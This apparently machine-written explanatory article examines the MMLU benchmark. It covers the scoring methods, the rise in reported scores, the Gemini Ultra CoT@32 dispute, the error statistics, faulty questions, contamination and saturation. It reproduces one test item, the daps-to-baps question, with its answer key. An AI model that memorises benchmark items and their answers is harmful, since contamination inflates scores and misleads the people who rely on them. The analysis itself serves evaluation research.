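# MMLU as the headline score in AI model releases, and its saturation

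## What is an MMLU score, and how did it rise from 44% to about 90%?

Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. A model's MMLU score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Researchers published the test in September 2020, and for about four years afterwards, MMLU was the score AI companies cited most often when they released a new model. Over that time, reported scores rose from 43.9%, for OpenAI's GPT-3, to around 90%.

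### The exam

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues set out to test models on subjects that people have to study, because they found existing tests inadequate. Researchers had introduced GLUE, a suite of language tasks, in 2018, and the top models outscored people on it within a year. The same happened with SuperGLUE, its harder 2019 successor, in about the same time. Models were training on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, but hardly any test measured what they had learned there about medicine or law. Several newer tests measured common sense, which almost every child has.

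Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Some subjects appear at more than one level, so high-school psychology and professional psychology count separately. The authors set aside five questions per subject as worked examples and 1,540 for tuning, and they count 14,079 in the test itself, with at least 100 in each subject. They chose multiple choice because a program can mark a letter, whereas there was no agreed way to mark free text.

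Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, scored 34.5% on the exam with no special training. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimates that experts would score about 89.8%, though that figure is partly guesswork.

### From a question to a percentage

One of the high-school mathematics questions uses three made-up units of measure. If four daps equal seven yaps, and five yaps equal three baps, how many daps equal 42 baps? The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30, and the right answer is C. Other questions need no working. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a 2023 article by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, uses as its example a question about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The test-taker either knows about the transporter protein GLUT4 or has to guess.

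The standard way to run the exam is 5-shot, which means that the prompt (the text the model receives) includes five solved questions before the real one. The prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject. Each solved question comes from that subject and includes its options, followed by "Answer:" and the correct letter. The prompt ends with the real question and a final "Answer:" with no letter after it. Every question in a subject uses the same five examples.

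At that point the model assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The tester compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most likely letter as the model's answer. If that letter is C, the answer to the daps question counts as correct. The tester does this for every question and calculates the share of correct answers.

The five examples show the model what kind of reply the exam calls for, without retraining it. They raised GPT-3's score from about 37.7% with no examples to 43.9%.

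Under this procedure, the model must go straight from the question to the letter C without writing out any steps, even though the daps question takes two conversions. For a chain-of-thought (CoT) score, the tester has the model write out its reasoning first and then picks the final letter out of the text. The model might write that 42 baps are 14 groups of three, which makes 14 × 5 = 70 yaps, and that 70 yaps are ten groups of seven, which makes 10 × 4 = 40 daps. Once it has written "70 yaps", it can use that result in the next step.

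Testers can use chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting with five examples (5-shot CoT) or with none (0-shot CoT). They can also sample many chains of thought for each question and combine the answers. Google used this method, with 32 chains per question, to get 90.04% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023.

### The climb

Almost all the models first tested on MMLU did poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the versions of GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did no better than guessing. Only the largest version, with 175 billion, did clearly better. It averaged 43.9%, with scores ranging from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model that its developers had trained further on other question-answering datasets, scored higher, at 48.9%.

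The next big step came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) reported 60.0% for Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Size helped most in subjects that depend on knowledge, but in high-school mathematics Gopher did worse than smaller models in its own family.

Rae and colleagues could compare this result with a forecast. Jacob Steinhardt, one of MMLU's authors, had published predictions from Hypermind, a platform where forecasters compete for prizes. In September 2021, 73 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Gopher passed the first figure in December 2021. Chinchilla, also from DeepMind, passed the second in March 2022 with 67.6%, fifteen months early. By June 2023, GPT-4 had scored 86.4%, 23 points above the forecast.

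Chinchilla showed that building bigger models was not the only way to raise MMLU scores. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) argued that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU.

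OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) then put GPT-4 at 86.4%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 75.2% for the best outside system it listed. Meta, whose models outsiders could download and run themselves, was well behind at that stage. Its paper *LLaMA* (2023) gives 63.4% for the largest model, LLaMA 65B. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, reported 68.9% for the 70-billion-parameter successor without fine-tuning, the same score the first LLaMA reached after brief fine-tuning on instructions. Meta caught up with GPT-4 in July 2024, when *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) listed 87.3% for Llama 3.1 405B.

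By then several models had scores close to the highest. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* gave 86.8% for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* gave 88.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months later. The addendum also quotes OpenAI's figure for GPT-4o, 88.7%, from a 0-shot CoT test. The highest score in the table below is 93%, for OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that score and cites MMLU as an example of a test that models had saturated before GPT-5 came out, meaning that scores had come close to the ceiling.

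| Model | Reported | 5-shot (%) | With chain of thought (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (OpenAI) | Sep 2020 | 43.9 | – | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Gopher 280B (DeepMind) | Dec 2021 | 60.0 | – | Rae and colleagues |
| Chinchilla 70B (DeepMind) | Mar 2022 | 67.6 | – | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| LLaMA 65B (Meta) | Feb 2023 | 63.4 | – | *LLaMA* |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | Mar 2023 | 70.0 | – | OpenAI |
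| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Mar 2023 | 86.4 | – | OpenAI |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | Jul 2023 | 68.9 | – | Touvron and colleagues |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | Dec 2023 | 83.7 | 90.04 (CoT@32) | Google; 5-shot figure via Anthropic |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | Mar 2024 | 86.8 | 88.2 (5-shot) | Anthropic |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | – | 88.7 (0-shot) | OpenAI, via Anthropic |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Jun 2024 | 88.7 | 90.4 (5-shot), 88.3 (0-shot) | Anthropic |
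| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Jul 2024 | 87.3 | 88.6 (0-shot) | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 2025 | – | 93 | Epoch AI |

Gains in the 5-shot column slowed after GPT-4. The score rose 42.5 points in the thirty months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only 2.3 points in the next fifteen months, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Companies liked the MMLU score because an exam score is easy to explain to customers and journalists. It combined results from 57 subjects into a single percentage, so developers could present it as a sign of general ability. GPT-3 had scored below 50%, which left each new generation room to show improvement. And since everyone used the same questions, developers could compare a new model with its rivals in one row of a table.

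Hoffmann and colleagues wrote their paper about how to allocate training compute, and their abstract called its MMLU result a "highlight". OpenAI discussed MMLU in the introduction to its GPT-4 report and listed it first in the table of academic benchmarks. Anthropic also listed it first in its main table for Claude 3, under the label "General reasoning". That label seems too broad, because the test was designed to measure what models had learned in pretraining, and many of its questions ask for a fact.

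### One model, several scores

The scores in those tables were less comparable than they looked. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public leaderboard for open models noticed that LLaMA 65B scored far lower there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face then used three common evaluation programs to test LLaMA 65B and other models, including Falcon 40B, the main open rival at the time. Each test used the same questions and five examples.

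| Test code | What counts as the model's answer | LLaMA 65B (%) | Falcon 40B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code from MMLU's authors | The likeliest of the four letters | 63.6 | 55.8 |
| HELM (Stanford) | The text the model would actually produce, which must be the right letter | 63.7 | 57.1 |
| Harness (EleutherAI, January 2023 version) | The likeliest of the four full answers, letter and wording together | 48.8 | 52.7 |

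The same model scored either 64% or 49% on the same exam. The original code is lenient in one respect, since it ignores everything except the four letters. A model gets the point if it ranks the right letter above the other three, even if it would have replied with an irrelevant word. HELM gives no point in that case.

The Harness instead calculated the probability of each answer's full text by combining the probabilities of all the pieces of text in it, so an option's length and phrasing, as well as its truth, could affect its chances of being chosen. Its prompts also differed slightly, leaving out the line that names the subject, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole gap.

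The gap between codes varied by model, so no fixed correction could convert one code's scores into another's. Falcon lost only three or four points under the Harness, while LLaMA, which had beaten it under the other two codes, lost enough to fall behind. GPT-NeoX-20B, a weak model that scored close to random guessing on the original code, gained seven points. Contributors to the Harness later rewrote its MMLU test to match the original.

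Hugging Face could settle the matter because anyone with enough computing power can run LLaMA. With a closed model, outsiders depend more on what the developer discloses. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites an outside team that measured 65.22% for a Gemini model, compared with the 71.8% Google had reported, both 5-shot. It adds that many developers publish too little about their prompts for anyone to repeat the test. Stanford therefore used a public test framework, so that results for different models come from the same code.

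Scores could be hard to compare even when developers stated their method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has three official MMLU scores, 88.3%, 88.7% and 90.4%, each from a different method. The addendum claims a new performance standard on MMLU, but its table lists no competitor's score for 5-shot CoT, the method that produced the 90.4%. The table gives a GPT-4o score only for 0-shot CoT, where GPT-4o leads by 88.7% to 88.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own 88.7% came from a different method, so a reader who overlooked the methods could wrongly conclude that the two models had tied.

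Written reasoning does not always raise the score. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% without it, 88.2% with 5-shot CoT and 85.7% with 0-shot CoT, so the examples seem to matter as much as the reasoning. In Meta's tests, the small Llama 3 8B gained 3.6 points from the switch to 0-shot CoT. Meta's table shows GPT-4o losing 0.4 points.

### How much of a gap is luck

Even if two developers used identical code and prompts, their scores would still depend partly on luck, because MMLU's questions are only a sample of those that could have been included. We can estimate the size of this effect with elementary statistics.

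Let p be the chance that a model answers a question of this kind correctly, and n the number of questions. One right-or-wrong result has a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n independent results has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of that is the standard error. For a score of 90% on 14,079 questions:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 14,079) ≈ 0.0025, or about 0.25 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. At a score of 90%, the standard error is about 0.25 points, so the interval runs from roughly 89.5% to 90.5%. When two independent scores are compared, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 0.36 points. Two scores near 90% therefore have to differ by about 0.7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

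Error bars didn't matter in the early years, when gaps were as large as Gopher's 16-point lead over GPT-3, but they matter a lot for the 2024 models. On 0-shot CoT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o scored 88.3%, 88.6% and 88.7%, too close to rank them. Anthropic described Claude 3 Opus's MMLU result as state of the art, but it led GPT-4 by only 0.4 points on the 5-shot test, and at that level a lead of about 0.8 points is needed to tell two models apart.

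The 0.7-point rule is somewhat strict because it treats the two models' scores as independent, when both models take the same exam and get the same easy questions right. Only the questions that exactly one model answers correctly help show which is better. If d is the share of such questions and n is the total number of questions, the standard error of a small difference is about √(d/n). If two models at 90% made errors independently, exactly one would be right on 18% of the questions, which gives the 0.36 points above. If that share were only 10%, the standard error would fall to 0.27 points and a gap of about half a point would be enough. This sharper test requires both models' answers to each question, but release tables give only total scores.

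Both thresholds account only for chance in which questions were sampled. They don't account for faulty questions, questions that appeared in a model's training data, or differences in test procedure. Anthropic lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 88.7% on the 5-shot test, while *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists it at 89.9% under the same heading. That 1.2-point gap for a single model is larger than the difference that should be enough to tell two models apart.

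## Did Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 and human experts?

On 6 December 2023, Google announced three Gemini models. Its announcement, *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), called the largest, Gemini Ultra, the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. Google's launch page compared Ultra's 90.0% with 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for GPT-4, the previous record holder. A note added that the tests of earlier models "use different prompting techniques".

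The two models were tested in very different ways. GPT-4's 86.4% came from the standard 5-shot test, with no written reasoning. Ultra's score came from CoT@32, which combines 32 written attempts at each question.

Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives scores for Ultra and GPT-4 under the same two methods. GPT-4 won on the 5-shot test, with 86.4% to Ultra's 83.7%, and Ultra won on CoT@32, with 90.04% to GPT-4's 87.29%. Both gaps are about 2.7 points, far more than luck in the choice of questions would produce.

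### How CoT@32 picks an answer

The tester has the model answer each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. The model chooses its words with some randomness, so the 32 chains of thought may end on different letters. If the share of chains that end on the most common letter is above a set threshold, that letter becomes the answer. Otherwise, the tester ignores all 32 chains and uses the greedy answer, the letter the model rates most likely when it replies without written reasoning. Google's team named this rule uncertainty routing.

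Suppose the threshold is 60%. On one question, 26 of the 32 chains (81%) end on C, so the answer is C. On another, 11 chains end on A, nine on B, seven on C and five on D. A leads with only 34%, so the tester uses the greedy answer instead, which could be any of the four.

The rule is meant to handle cases where written reasoning makes a model's answer worse. If the model's chains of thought often disagree on a question, they are probably unreliable, and its immediate answer may be more likely to be right.

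Google's team tuned the threshold separately for Ultra and GPT-4, using MMLU's 1,540 validation questions, which are set aside for this kind of adjustment. The tuning looks legitimate, because it sets only one number per model, on questions that don't count towards the final score, and so can do little to inflate that score. Tuning separately also avoids giving either model a threshold that suits it poorly. A threshold of zero would always give the majority answer, and an impossibly high one would always give the greedy answer, so the best threshold can do no worse than either method on the validation questions.

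### Where the extra points came from

An appendix to the *Gemini* report breaks down the CoT@32 result. The table below combines that breakdown with the 5-shot scores and the launch page's comparison.

| Method | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot, as each company reported it | 83.7 | 86.4 | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Greedy answer only, Google's tests | 84.0 | 84.2 | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
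| Majority of 32 chains, no routing | 85.0 | 87.3 | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| CoT@32 with uncertainty routing | 90.04 | 87.29 | Ultra by 2.75 |
| Launch page: CoT@32 for Ultra, 5-shot for GPT-4 | 90.0 | 86.4 | Ultra by 3.6 |

GPT-4 gained about three points from the 32 chains and nothing more from routing. Ultra gained only one point from the chains and another five from routing. Without routing, Ultra trails GPT-4 in every matched comparison in the table, although the 0.2-point gap between the greedy answers is too small to be meaningful.

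A method scoring 84% and a method scoring 85% can combine to reach 90% if they fail on different questions. The numbers below are invented, but they reproduce Ultra's three totals.

| Questions | Share of the exam | Majority answer right | Greedy answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chains agree | 80% | 95% | 87.5% |
| The chains disagree | 20% | 45% | 70% |

The total for each method is its accuracy in each row, weighted by that row's share of the exam:

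Majority only: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 45 = 76 + 9 = 85%

Greedy only: 0.8 × 87.5 + 0.2 × 70 = 70 + 14 = 84%

Routing: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 76 + 14 = 90%

Routing uses the better method in each row. Its gain over a plain majority vote is the share of questions on which the chains disagree, multiplied by the greedy answer's advantage on those questions. Here that is 0.2 × 25, or five points. Ultra's real figures must have the same product, but many pairs of numbers do. For example, the chains could disagree on 40% of the questions, with the greedy answer ahead by 12.5 points on those questions.

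Whatever the true split, a large gain from routing means that the model's written reasoning did worse than its greedy answers on a good part of the exam. Routing worked around this weakness in Ultra. GPT-4 gained nothing from routing, so either agreement among its chains rarely fell below the threshold or its greedy answers were no better when it did.

Google's public explanation of the method only partly fits this rule. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that it lets Gemini "think more carefully before answering difficult questions" and so improve on its first impression. That fairly describes the questions where the chains agree. When the chains disagree, presumably on some of the hardest questions, the rule discards their reasoning and uses the first impression.

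### Was the comparison fair?

Critics first objected that the headline compared scores from different prompting methods. Stanford CRFM wrote that it was "not a controlled comparison", because the change of method had raised Ultra's score so much. The Decoder, an AI news site, pointed out that Ultra led only under the more complex of the two prompting methods, and that Google had not featured the other result prominently. In *Gemini vs. GPT4*, the Hugging Face user patrickvonplaten listed only the results from comparable set-ups. Ultra lost to GPT-4 on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and won by half a point or less on MATH and BIG-Bench Hard. He concluded that Google's own numbers did not really show a better model.

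Another complaint was that nobody could use the product in the way Google had tested it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wondered when users would be able to switch on this kind of sampling. A chatbot normally gives one reply to a question, whereas CoT@32 uses 32 long replies and a short one. It also needs an answer that a program can count, such as a letter, so it has no obvious equivalent for an email or an essay. Ultra was not on general release either. Google planned to offer it to developers and business customers early in 2024, so most outsiders could not yet check the score.

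Mowshowitz also suggested, with heavy sarcasm, that someone had been gaming the benchmark, because a score of 90.04% is only about six questions out of 14,079 above 90%. He had no evidence beyond the score itself. But the worry is reasonable in general, since a developer who can choose the method and the number of samples has several chances to pass a round number.

Google can reasonably defend its disclosure. Its main results table gives both methods for both models, and the launch page included the note about prompting. To compare the models properly on CoT@32, its team ran GPT-4 through OpenAI's API in November 2023 and gave it its own threshold. The appendix with the unflattering breakdown was there almost from the start, as a copy of the *Gemini* report archived on 11 December includes it. Google's public results table also shows a clear loss on HellaSwag, where Gemini Ultra scored 87.8%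 against GPT-4's 95.3%. However, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Ultra* product page repeats the claim about human experts with no note on method.

The mismatch also mattered less than the critics implied. If Google had printed GPT-4's matched score of 87.3% on the launch page, Ultra's lead would have shrunk from 3.6 points to about 2.7, which is still a clear lead. The choice of CoT@32 as the method for the headline comparison determined which model came out ahead.

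The critics' preferred comparison, 83.7% for Gemini Ultra against 86.4% for GPT-4, isn't controlled either. Google measured Ultra's score and OpenAI measured GPT-4's, and Stanford CRFM notes that OpenAI tested a private version of GPT-4. When Stanford ran the public June 2023 version on its standard 5-shot test, GPT-4 scored 82.4%, four points below OpenAI's figure. Google's greedy result for GPT-4, 84.2%, is also lower than OpenAI's. Stanford's table doesn't include Ultra, but it does include the smaller Gemini Pro, which scored 1.8 points below Google's figure. On simple prompts, then, the evidence ranges from a tie to a modest lead for GPT-4.

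### Microsoft's reply

About a week after the launch, Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, published a higher score for GPT-4. Its researchers had already developed Medprompt, a prompting method for medical exam questions. Medprompt chooses worked examples to suit each question, has the model write out its reasoning, and combines the answers from several calls to the model. *Steering at the Frontier* applied Medprompt to all of MMLU, using the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

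GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls per question and 89.56% with 20. Microsoft's team then added a set of simpler prompts and a policy for choosing between the simple and the elaborate answers, based partly on GPT-4's confidence in each. This method, called Medprompt+, scored 90.10%, which the team announced as the highest MMLU score to date. Microsoft acknowledged that Google had used a related method. Both companies had found that a model does better when its quick answers are sometimes used instead of its long ones.

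The new record was 0.06 points above Ultra's, a difference of about eight questions, which is effectively a tie. The result was also no easier for outsiders to reproduce than Google's, because Medprompt+ needed confidence scores that OpenAI's public interface did not yet provide.

Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*, had little patience with either company. Microsoft could not know what Ultra would score with Medprompt+, he argued, because it had no access to Ultra, and without a fair comparison the numbers were marketing. He made the same charge against Google. Against Microsoft it holds. Against Google it is only partly right, since Google did have access to GPT-4 and did test it with CoT@32. (Lambert also described Ultra's test as "32-shot", a common confusion. The 32 refers to sampled answers, not to solved examples in the prompt.)

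Microsoft's result undermined the launch claim in one respect. Google had presented 86.4% as the score to beat, and a few days' work on prompts raised GPT-4's score to 3.7 points above that. Ultra's own score rose 6.3 points between the 5-shot test and CoT@32. Both gains are larger than any gap between the two models when they were tested the same way. At this level, an MMLU score depended at least as much on the prompting as on which of the two models was tested.

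Microsoft's other results may be more useful for judging which model was better overall, because several of them used plain prompts. With no worked examples, GPT-4 scored 68.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, where Google had reported 53.2% for Ultra. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-4 scored 87.8% to Ultra's 74.4%. Microsoft had an interest in the outcome and used a newer GPT-4 than the one in most of Google's comparisons, but the gaps are too wide to be due to chance. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, for roughly a year after March 2023. That period includes the Gemini launch, but it is evidence against Ultra only to the extent that the index had enough results to rate it.

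Elaborate prompting soon became much less useful. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), a follow-up from Microsoft, found that OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, without special prompting, largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt. Adding solved examples to the prompt made o1-preview perform worse.

### The human experts

The 89.8% human-expert score on Google's launch page is an estimate that Hendrycks and colleagues made without giving MMLU to experts. Many of the questions came from real exams, and for these they used the 95th-percentile score among the exam's test-takers. For the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the basis of MMLU's professional medicine questions, that score is around 87%. Where they could not find such a figure, they made "an educated guess", and they combined all these numbers to get 89.8%.

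The "human expert" is therefore a hypothetical group of specialists, with a top medical candidate answering the medicine questions, a top law candidate answering the law questions, and so on through 57 subjects. Probably no single person could match it. The only people whose MMLU scores the paper reports are the crowd workers, who scored 34.5%, about 55 points below Ultra. A model that comes near the group's level in so many fields has broader exam knowledge than any individual. This is true of Ultra even at 83.7%, and it was already true of GPT-4.

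It is harder to say whether Ultra outperformed the committee. Its margin is 0.24 points, or about 34 questions. That is about one standard error, so Ultra could easily have scored below the committee on a different sample of similar questions.

The 89.8% figure is an estimate, but that calculation treats it as exact. If the authors had to guess for a quarter of the test, and their guesses were one point too low on average, the true figure would be 0.25 points higher and Ultra's lead would be gone. Guesses about exam results could easily be off by more than a point in either direction. Mistakes in MMLU's answer key add to the uncertainty, since they affect a model's score but not the results of the real exams.

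Google's team wrote in the abstract of the *Gemini* report that Ultra was the first model "to achieve human-expert performance" on MMLU, a more careful claim than the announcement's "outperform". That is a reasonable reading of the CoT@32 score if "human-expert" means the 2020 estimate, but a 0.24-point margin is too small to support "outperform". Both claims also depend on the method, since Ultra scored 6.1 points below the estimate on the 5-shot test and 4.8 points below it with a majority vote and no routing.

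Letting the model reason before it answers arguably makes the comparison with people fairer, since exam candidates can work through a problem on paper before they choose an option, and a model taking the 5-shot test can't. But the model also got 32 attempts at each question, merged using a rule tuned on 1,540 other questions, and no exam candidate gets that. A single written attempt at each question would be closer to what the human test-takers did.

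## Why did scores stall near 90%, and can MMLU still separate the best models?

A model that scores 90% on MMLU misses about 1,400 questions. Probably around 600 of those are faulty, because the answer key is wrong or the wording is too unclear to settle on an answer. The other 800 or so are sound. The leading models of 2024 could therefore still improve, but by less than the full ten points.

### Faulty questions

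Fourteen experts re-checked 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024). They looked for each question's original source and compared the source's answer with MMLU's key. They found faults in 57 of the 100 virology questions and none of the 100 philosophy questions. After weighting each subject by its size, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

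Some errors in MMLU's questions are obvious. One formal logic question has two options that differ only by a redundant pair of brackets, but only the one with the brackets is marked correct. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16" but doesn't include it. The answer key is wrong for 33 of the 100 virology questions. Many of these are easy, so the answers were probably garbled in copying.

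The 6.49% estimate has a sampling error of about half a point. Most of that uncertainty comes from professional law, the largest subject, where 18 of the 100 questions were faulty. Experts can also disagree about what counts as unclear. When three annotators checked the same questions, they agreed completely on which formal logic questions were faulty, but agreed less on virology and human sexuality.

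These faults put a ceiling on the score. A flawless model that lost every faulty question would score 100 − 6.49, or about 93.5%. The actual ceiling is higher because a model can still match the answer key on some of these questions. If it matched the key on a third of them, the ceiling would be 93.5 + 6.49/3, or about 95.7%.

A third is a reasonable guess. The table below lists each type of fault, its share of the total, and the rough chance that a flawless model would match the key. The shares come from Gema and colleagues, but the chances are assumptions.

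| Fault | Share of the exam (%) | Assumed chance of matching the key | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear question or options | 2.91 | 1/2 | 1.46 |
| More than one right answer | 1.54 | 1/2 | 0.77 |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42 | 0 | 0 |
| No right answer | 0.62 | 1/4 | 0.16 |
| All faults | 6.49 | – | about 2.4 |

This gives a ceiling of 95.9%. Actual scores in virology also suggest that faulty questions hold scores down. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 60% on the whole subject but 91% on its sound questions. The sound questions, 43% of the subject, therefore supplied about 39 of the 60 points. The other 21 came from the faulty 57%, so the model matched the answer key on just over a third of the faulty questions.

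Under the one-third assumption, a model that scores 90% gets 2.2 points from faulty questions and 87.8 from sound ones. It answers about 94% of the sound questions correctly. Of the 10 points it loses, 4.3 are due to faulty questions and 5.7 to its own mistakes.

The same calculation makes the stall look less severe, because near the ceiling a small gain in score can mean a large drop in the error rate. GPT-4's score of 86.4% implies that it missed sound questions worth 9.3 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 88.7%, missed 7.0 points' worth, so a gain of 2.3 points on the exam removed a quarter of the mistakes on sound questions. OpenAI's o3, at 93%, missed only about 2.7 points' worth, although it reasoned at length before answering and the other two answered directly.

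### Contamination

A model can beat the ceiling by choosing wrong answers that the key marks as correct, but it is unlikely to do that unless it has seen the key. This could happen through contamination, the presence of test questions in training data. MMLU is an obvious candidate because its questions came from public websites and the exam has been online since 2020. Contamination pushes scores up, so it can't explain why they stopped rising, but it could lift many models to a similar level and hide real differences between them.

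Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as contaminated if the top five results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and gave the right answer word for word. By that rule, about 71 of the questions (13.8%) were contaminated.

This measures how easy the questions are to find online, which is only loosely related to what a model was trained on. A search can find pages that never entered the training data and miss reworded copies that did. The figures for single subjects are very unreliable. Philosophy's rate of 66.7%, the highest, is six questions out of nine. Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that contamination adds about four points to scores, but they get this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and then by 0.4, not by measuring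 a change in any model's score.

A second experiment did measure accuracy. Six models answered 100 MMLU questions from six subjects, first in the original wording and then in versions that describe the key people or things without naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Memorisation of the original wording could explain the drop, but so could the indirect versions being harder.

There are other reasons for caution. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and its own accuracy did not fall. Any mistake it made that changed a question's meaning would also count as a drop. If a quarter of a model's answers change between versions, the standard error on 100 questions is five points, which is larger than the drop for two of the models. The paper's breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points, but this should match the overall average of seven. The starting scores are also strangely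 low: on the original questions, GPT-4o got 58.8% and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, got 29.2%, which is close to guessing. There was probably a fault in the test set-up, such as misread replies.

In a third experiment, the models had to fill in either a missing word in the question or a missing wrong option. Reddy and Karmakar report signs of memorisation on 72.5% of the questions. That figure seems much too high, since filling in a missing word from context is what language models are trained to do. Reproducing a wrong option exactly is better evidence of memorisation, and the models did so 14.2% of the time on average. Some of those options can still be deduced, for example when the other three are "True, True", "True, False" and "False, False".

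Questions with wrong answer keys allow a clearer test of memorisation. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, and they suggest memorisation as a possible cause. But most of the faulty questions in those two subjects have more than one right answer, so a model could match the key without having memorised it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied the idea to benchmarks other than MMLU. One reward model (a model trained to grade other models' replies) agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. They couldn't tell whether it had trained on the test data or had been tuned too closely to that kind of benchmark.

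The scores limit how much of the answer key models can have memorised. A model that had memorised all of it would repeat its mistakes and score close to 100%, but o3 scored 93%, below even the pessimistic ceiling. Some contamination is very likely, but this evidence isn't enough to estimate its effect reliably.

### Are there enough questions to separate five models?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest the test seems to allow. It calls a benchmark stagnated when the top models are indistinguishable but still well below that level, because a new kind of model might yet pull ahead.

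Their saturation index runs from 0 to 1. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise in their scores. Let s₁ and s₅ be those two scores, written as fractions, and let m be the effective number of questions:

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Index = e^(−R²)

If the gap is small compared with the noise, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. An index from 0.7 up to 0.9 counts as "high", and one below 0.01 as "very low". By default, m is the square root of the actual number of questions. The version of MMLU that researchers now use has 14,042 questions, so m is about 118.

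Now take five models near 90%, with the best at 91% and the fifth at 89%:

| | Default (square root) | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of questions | 118 | 14,042 |
| Standard error of the gap | 3.9 points | 0.36 points |
| R | 0.51 | 5.6 |
| Index | 0.77 (high) | almost 0 (very low) |

The same five scores put MMLU near one end of the scale or at the other, depending on whether the calculation uses the square root of the number of questions or the full number. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their 60 benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise dominate the results. This is a sensible way to compare benchmarks, but it doesn't estimate the noise in any one of them. When they switched to the full count, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18.3% kept the same label. Their finding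 that 29 of the 60 are highly saturated also depends on this choice.

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) give a better argument for a small effective sample size. They point out that questions within a subject share sources and formats, so they are not independent, and they put the effective sample size closer to 57, the number of subjects, than to 14,042, the number of questions. The smaller number applies if we want to know how two models would compare on subjects that MMLU leaves out. If we only want to know which is better at the 57 subjects it covers, the effective sample size is closer to the full count.

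MMLU has enough questions to detect a two-point gap between models, which is more than five standard errors. The number of questions alone therefore can't explain why the exam stopped separating the best models.

Differences in testing procedure are the more likely cause. Changing the prompt moved Claude 3 Opus's score by up to 2.5 points, and Stanford's run of GPT-4 scored four points below OpenAI's. Those shifts are larger than most gaps between leading models in 2024.

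Faulty questions matter less for how models rank, since they lower every model's score. Gema and colleagues do report large changes in rank. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th place to first once they removed the faulty questions. But it tied with three other models, and only 43 questions were left. All ten models in the comparison answered 37 to 40 of them correctly, so one lucky guess could move a model several places.

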